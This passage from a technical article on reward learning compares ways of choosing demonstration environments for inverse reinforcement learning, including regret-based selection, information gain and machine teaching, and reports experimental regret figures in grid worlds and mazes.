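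When the target environment is outside the available set, no selection rule can reduce the bias described earlier. The designer would have to add environments that reveal the missing parts of the reward. A wrong assumption about the expert's randomness also leaves an error, which grows with the square of the relative mistake, so a 50% mistake produces up to 25 times as much error as a 10% mistake.

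### Twenty demonstrations instead of a hundred

In one experiment, the available environments were 100 mazes with 49 squares each, and the agent earned rewards by waiting on three goal squares. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. With a warm-up that took a third of the budget, it needed about 60.

Villin and colleagues' earlier comparison of one demonstration environment with ten also tested rules for choosing among the ten. In the evenly diverse sets all the environments differed from one another to a similar extent, while the unevenly diverse sets mixed similar and isolated ones. The figures are the largest regret in any unseen environment:

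| | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through the environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| RIME | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
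| GAIL, one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |

In the evenly diverse sets, choosing among the ten environments hardly mattered, and the active rule picked them about equally often. In the unevenly diverse sets, choosing well reduced the regret by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gained by going from one environment to ten. There, the rule mostly picked the most isolated environment and those whose rewards transferred well to most of the others. In both kinds of set, learning a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, so a designer who can't vary the environment may be better off with imitation.

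The warm-up did not help in these experiments. In the unevenly diverse sets, spending a third of the budget on the warm-up raised the final regret in the available environments by about 15%, and spending the whole budget on it about tripled the regret. Villin and colleagues still need the warm-up for their theorem, but they suggest that active selection may naturally start with environments that reveal something new, which the warm-up was meant to ensure.

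The experiments also included choosing all the environments in advance, for cases where the expert is available only once. One version did almost as well as active selection in the unevenly diverse sets, with a largest regret of 0.126 in unseen environments. In the mazes, choosing in advance did worse than cycling through the environments.

### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

About a third of the 100 mazes were unsolvable because walls blocked every goal, and active selection often chose these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had argued against picking layouts at random because some would be unsolvable and "yield no information at all".

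The entropy-regularised behaviour model explains why Villin and colleagues found otherwise. If no goal is within reach but the layout is open, an entropy-regularised expert chooses evenly among its actions, because no reachable square is better than another. This is evidence that those squares all have the same reward, which removes much of the uncertainty about a maze where most squares are worth nothing. An optimal expert with nothing to gain could stand still, and the learner couldn't tell whether it was indifferent or liked that square. If walls enclose the expert in its starting square, neither kind of expert reveals anything about the rest of the maze.

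A Boltzmann expert also chooses evenly when all its options are equally good, so ED-BIRL could in principle learn from such mazes too. It might also select them, because whether a maze is solvable depends on where the true rewards are, which is still uncertain. If the posterior still gives some probability to a reward on certain ordinary squares, the expected regret can be high in a maze that contains only those squares. But once the same policy is best under every candidate reward, regret is zero and the selection rule gives no reason to ask for a demonstration, even though a noisy expert's choices might still reveal the size of a preference. In the menu $\{v,x\}$, for example, they would reveal whether $R_2$ or $10R_2$ was true.

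Unsolvable mazes seem riskier with human demonstrators. Someone who finds every goal blocked may give up, or wait beside the wall closest to a goal. A learner whose model assumes uniformly random wandering would wrongly infer a preference from this behaviour.

### Choosing by information alone

Other methods select informative environments without considering regret. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) chooses the environment where the expert's behaviour has the highest entropy, meaning it is hardest to predict, and reports that this improves reward learning. If the expert's behaviour follows exactly from its reward, it can be unpredictable only because the reward is uncertain. A noisy expert can also be unpredictable because its choices are partly random. For example, its choice between two identical outcomes has the maximum entropy of one bit but reveals nothing about its reward.

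Expected information gain corrects for this by subtracting the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(T)=\mathcal{H}(\text{behaviour in }T)-\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\mathcal{H}(\text{behaviour in }T\mid R)\big].$$

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bajgar and colleagues, applies this criterion to whole demonstrations in grid worlds. In this study, which the researchers describe as preliminary, the learner ended up less uncertain about the reward and with a better policy.

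In the four-outcome example with a Boltzmann expert and $c=1$, the information gain is 0 for $\{v,x\}$, 0.80 bits for $\{u,v\}$ and 0.93 bits for $\{u,v,w\}$, so information gain and regret rank the three sets in the same order. The two rankings differ when the learner is uncertain about something unimportant. Suppose the rewards of two further outcomes differ by 0.01 and the learner has no idea which is better. An optimal expert's choice between them would provide a full bit, as much as its choice from $\{u,v,w\}$, but the regret is only 0.005. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret for this reason. They argue that learning about states that no optimal policy visits in any available environment would waste the expert's time.

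A learner that can't change the environment can still choose the state from which the expert demonstrates. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also by Bajgar and colleagues, proves that while the learner's policy still has too high a probability of a serious error, there is a state where the expert's next action has an expected information gain of at least

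$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error the learner will tolerate, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and $\beta$ is the expert's reliability. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=10$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is about $2\times10^{-7}$ units of information, so it guarantees progress but gives little indication of how many questions the learner will need. Questions about states can produce a good policy for the expert's own environment, but they can't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, which remains even when the learner knows what the expert does in every state.

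### Teachers and other kinds of feedback

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a teacher who knows the true reward choose the environments. This approach doesn't help a learner whose expert can't state the reward, but it suggests how few environments could be enough.

The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory, or press an emergency stop. When the teacher makes no mistakes, each piece of feedback gives one or more linear constraints on the reward weights, for example that one trajectory is at least as good as another. The algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), lists all the constraints that the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints until none are left, then picks individual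 pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 small grid worlds and 50 lava mazes, holding out ten of each. With demonstrations, it needed 4.3 grid worlds or 5.5 lava mazes on average, and regret was zero in the held-out grid worlds and close to zero in the held-out lava mazes. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random used 5.2 grid worlds or 7.1 lava mazes and left more regret. Emergency stops needed the most lava mazes, 12 on average. In the example that the researchers map in detail, emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other kinds of feedback left none.

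Demonstrations were the most efficient feedback when feedback was limited, because each one shows that the expert's trajectory is better than all the alternatives. In a two-feature grid world, it took 15 to 20 comparisons of two trajectories to narrow the reward down almost as far as demonstrations did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons are the most informative, since they can also rank two bad trajectories or two that start in different places.

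We can detect potential shaping without a second environment by asking the expert to compare starting points, because shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to a trajectory's total reward, and this term depends on where the trajectory starts. At the junction, we could ask a noisy expert whether it would rather start in the west room or the east room. It would pick each half the time under the true reward, but would nearly always pick west under the shaped reward, which makes starting in the east room worse by 10. A few such questions could make the demonstration with swapped corridors unnecessary, if the expert can judge situations it hasn't experienced.

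### What choosing costs

ED-AIRL must train a policy for the joint estimate and for every reward on its list, in each candidate environment. Choosing five environments with five candidates per round takes about 70 training runs for selection alone, and choosing ten with ten candidates per round takes 540. A run on one of the robot tasks took between half a day and a full day on one machine. Villin and colleagues' rule needs no extra planning because it reuses the policies already computed during reward estimation. But it depends on a single estimate and on knowing how random the expert is.

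Building environments can be easy, as when a designer moves walls in a simulator or changes the weight of an object that a robot has to lift. When it is hard, the learner can take many demonstrations from each environment before moving on. Batching demonstrations this way does not weaken Villin and colleagues' guarantee up to a certain batch size, as long as the warm-up uses at most half the budget. That size grows with the square of a demonstration's length, and extra demonstrations beyond it in the same round no longer improve the bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest building a few new candidate environments each round instead of preparing the whole set in advance.

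Scale is a more serious limitation. ED-BIRL and the method of Villin et al. have worked only in problems with a few dozen states, where the learner can plan exactly. ED-AIRL handles continuous tasks, but its advantage over random selection in those tasks is uncertain. For large problems, the evidence so far is stronger for collecting demonstrations in several clearly different environments than for any particular rule for choosing those environments.

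All these experiments used simulated experts that knew their environments perfectly. A person who faces a new layout after every demonstration may take detours because they are still learning it, and the learner would misinterpret those detours as preferences. Changing the environment more often would produce more of these detours.
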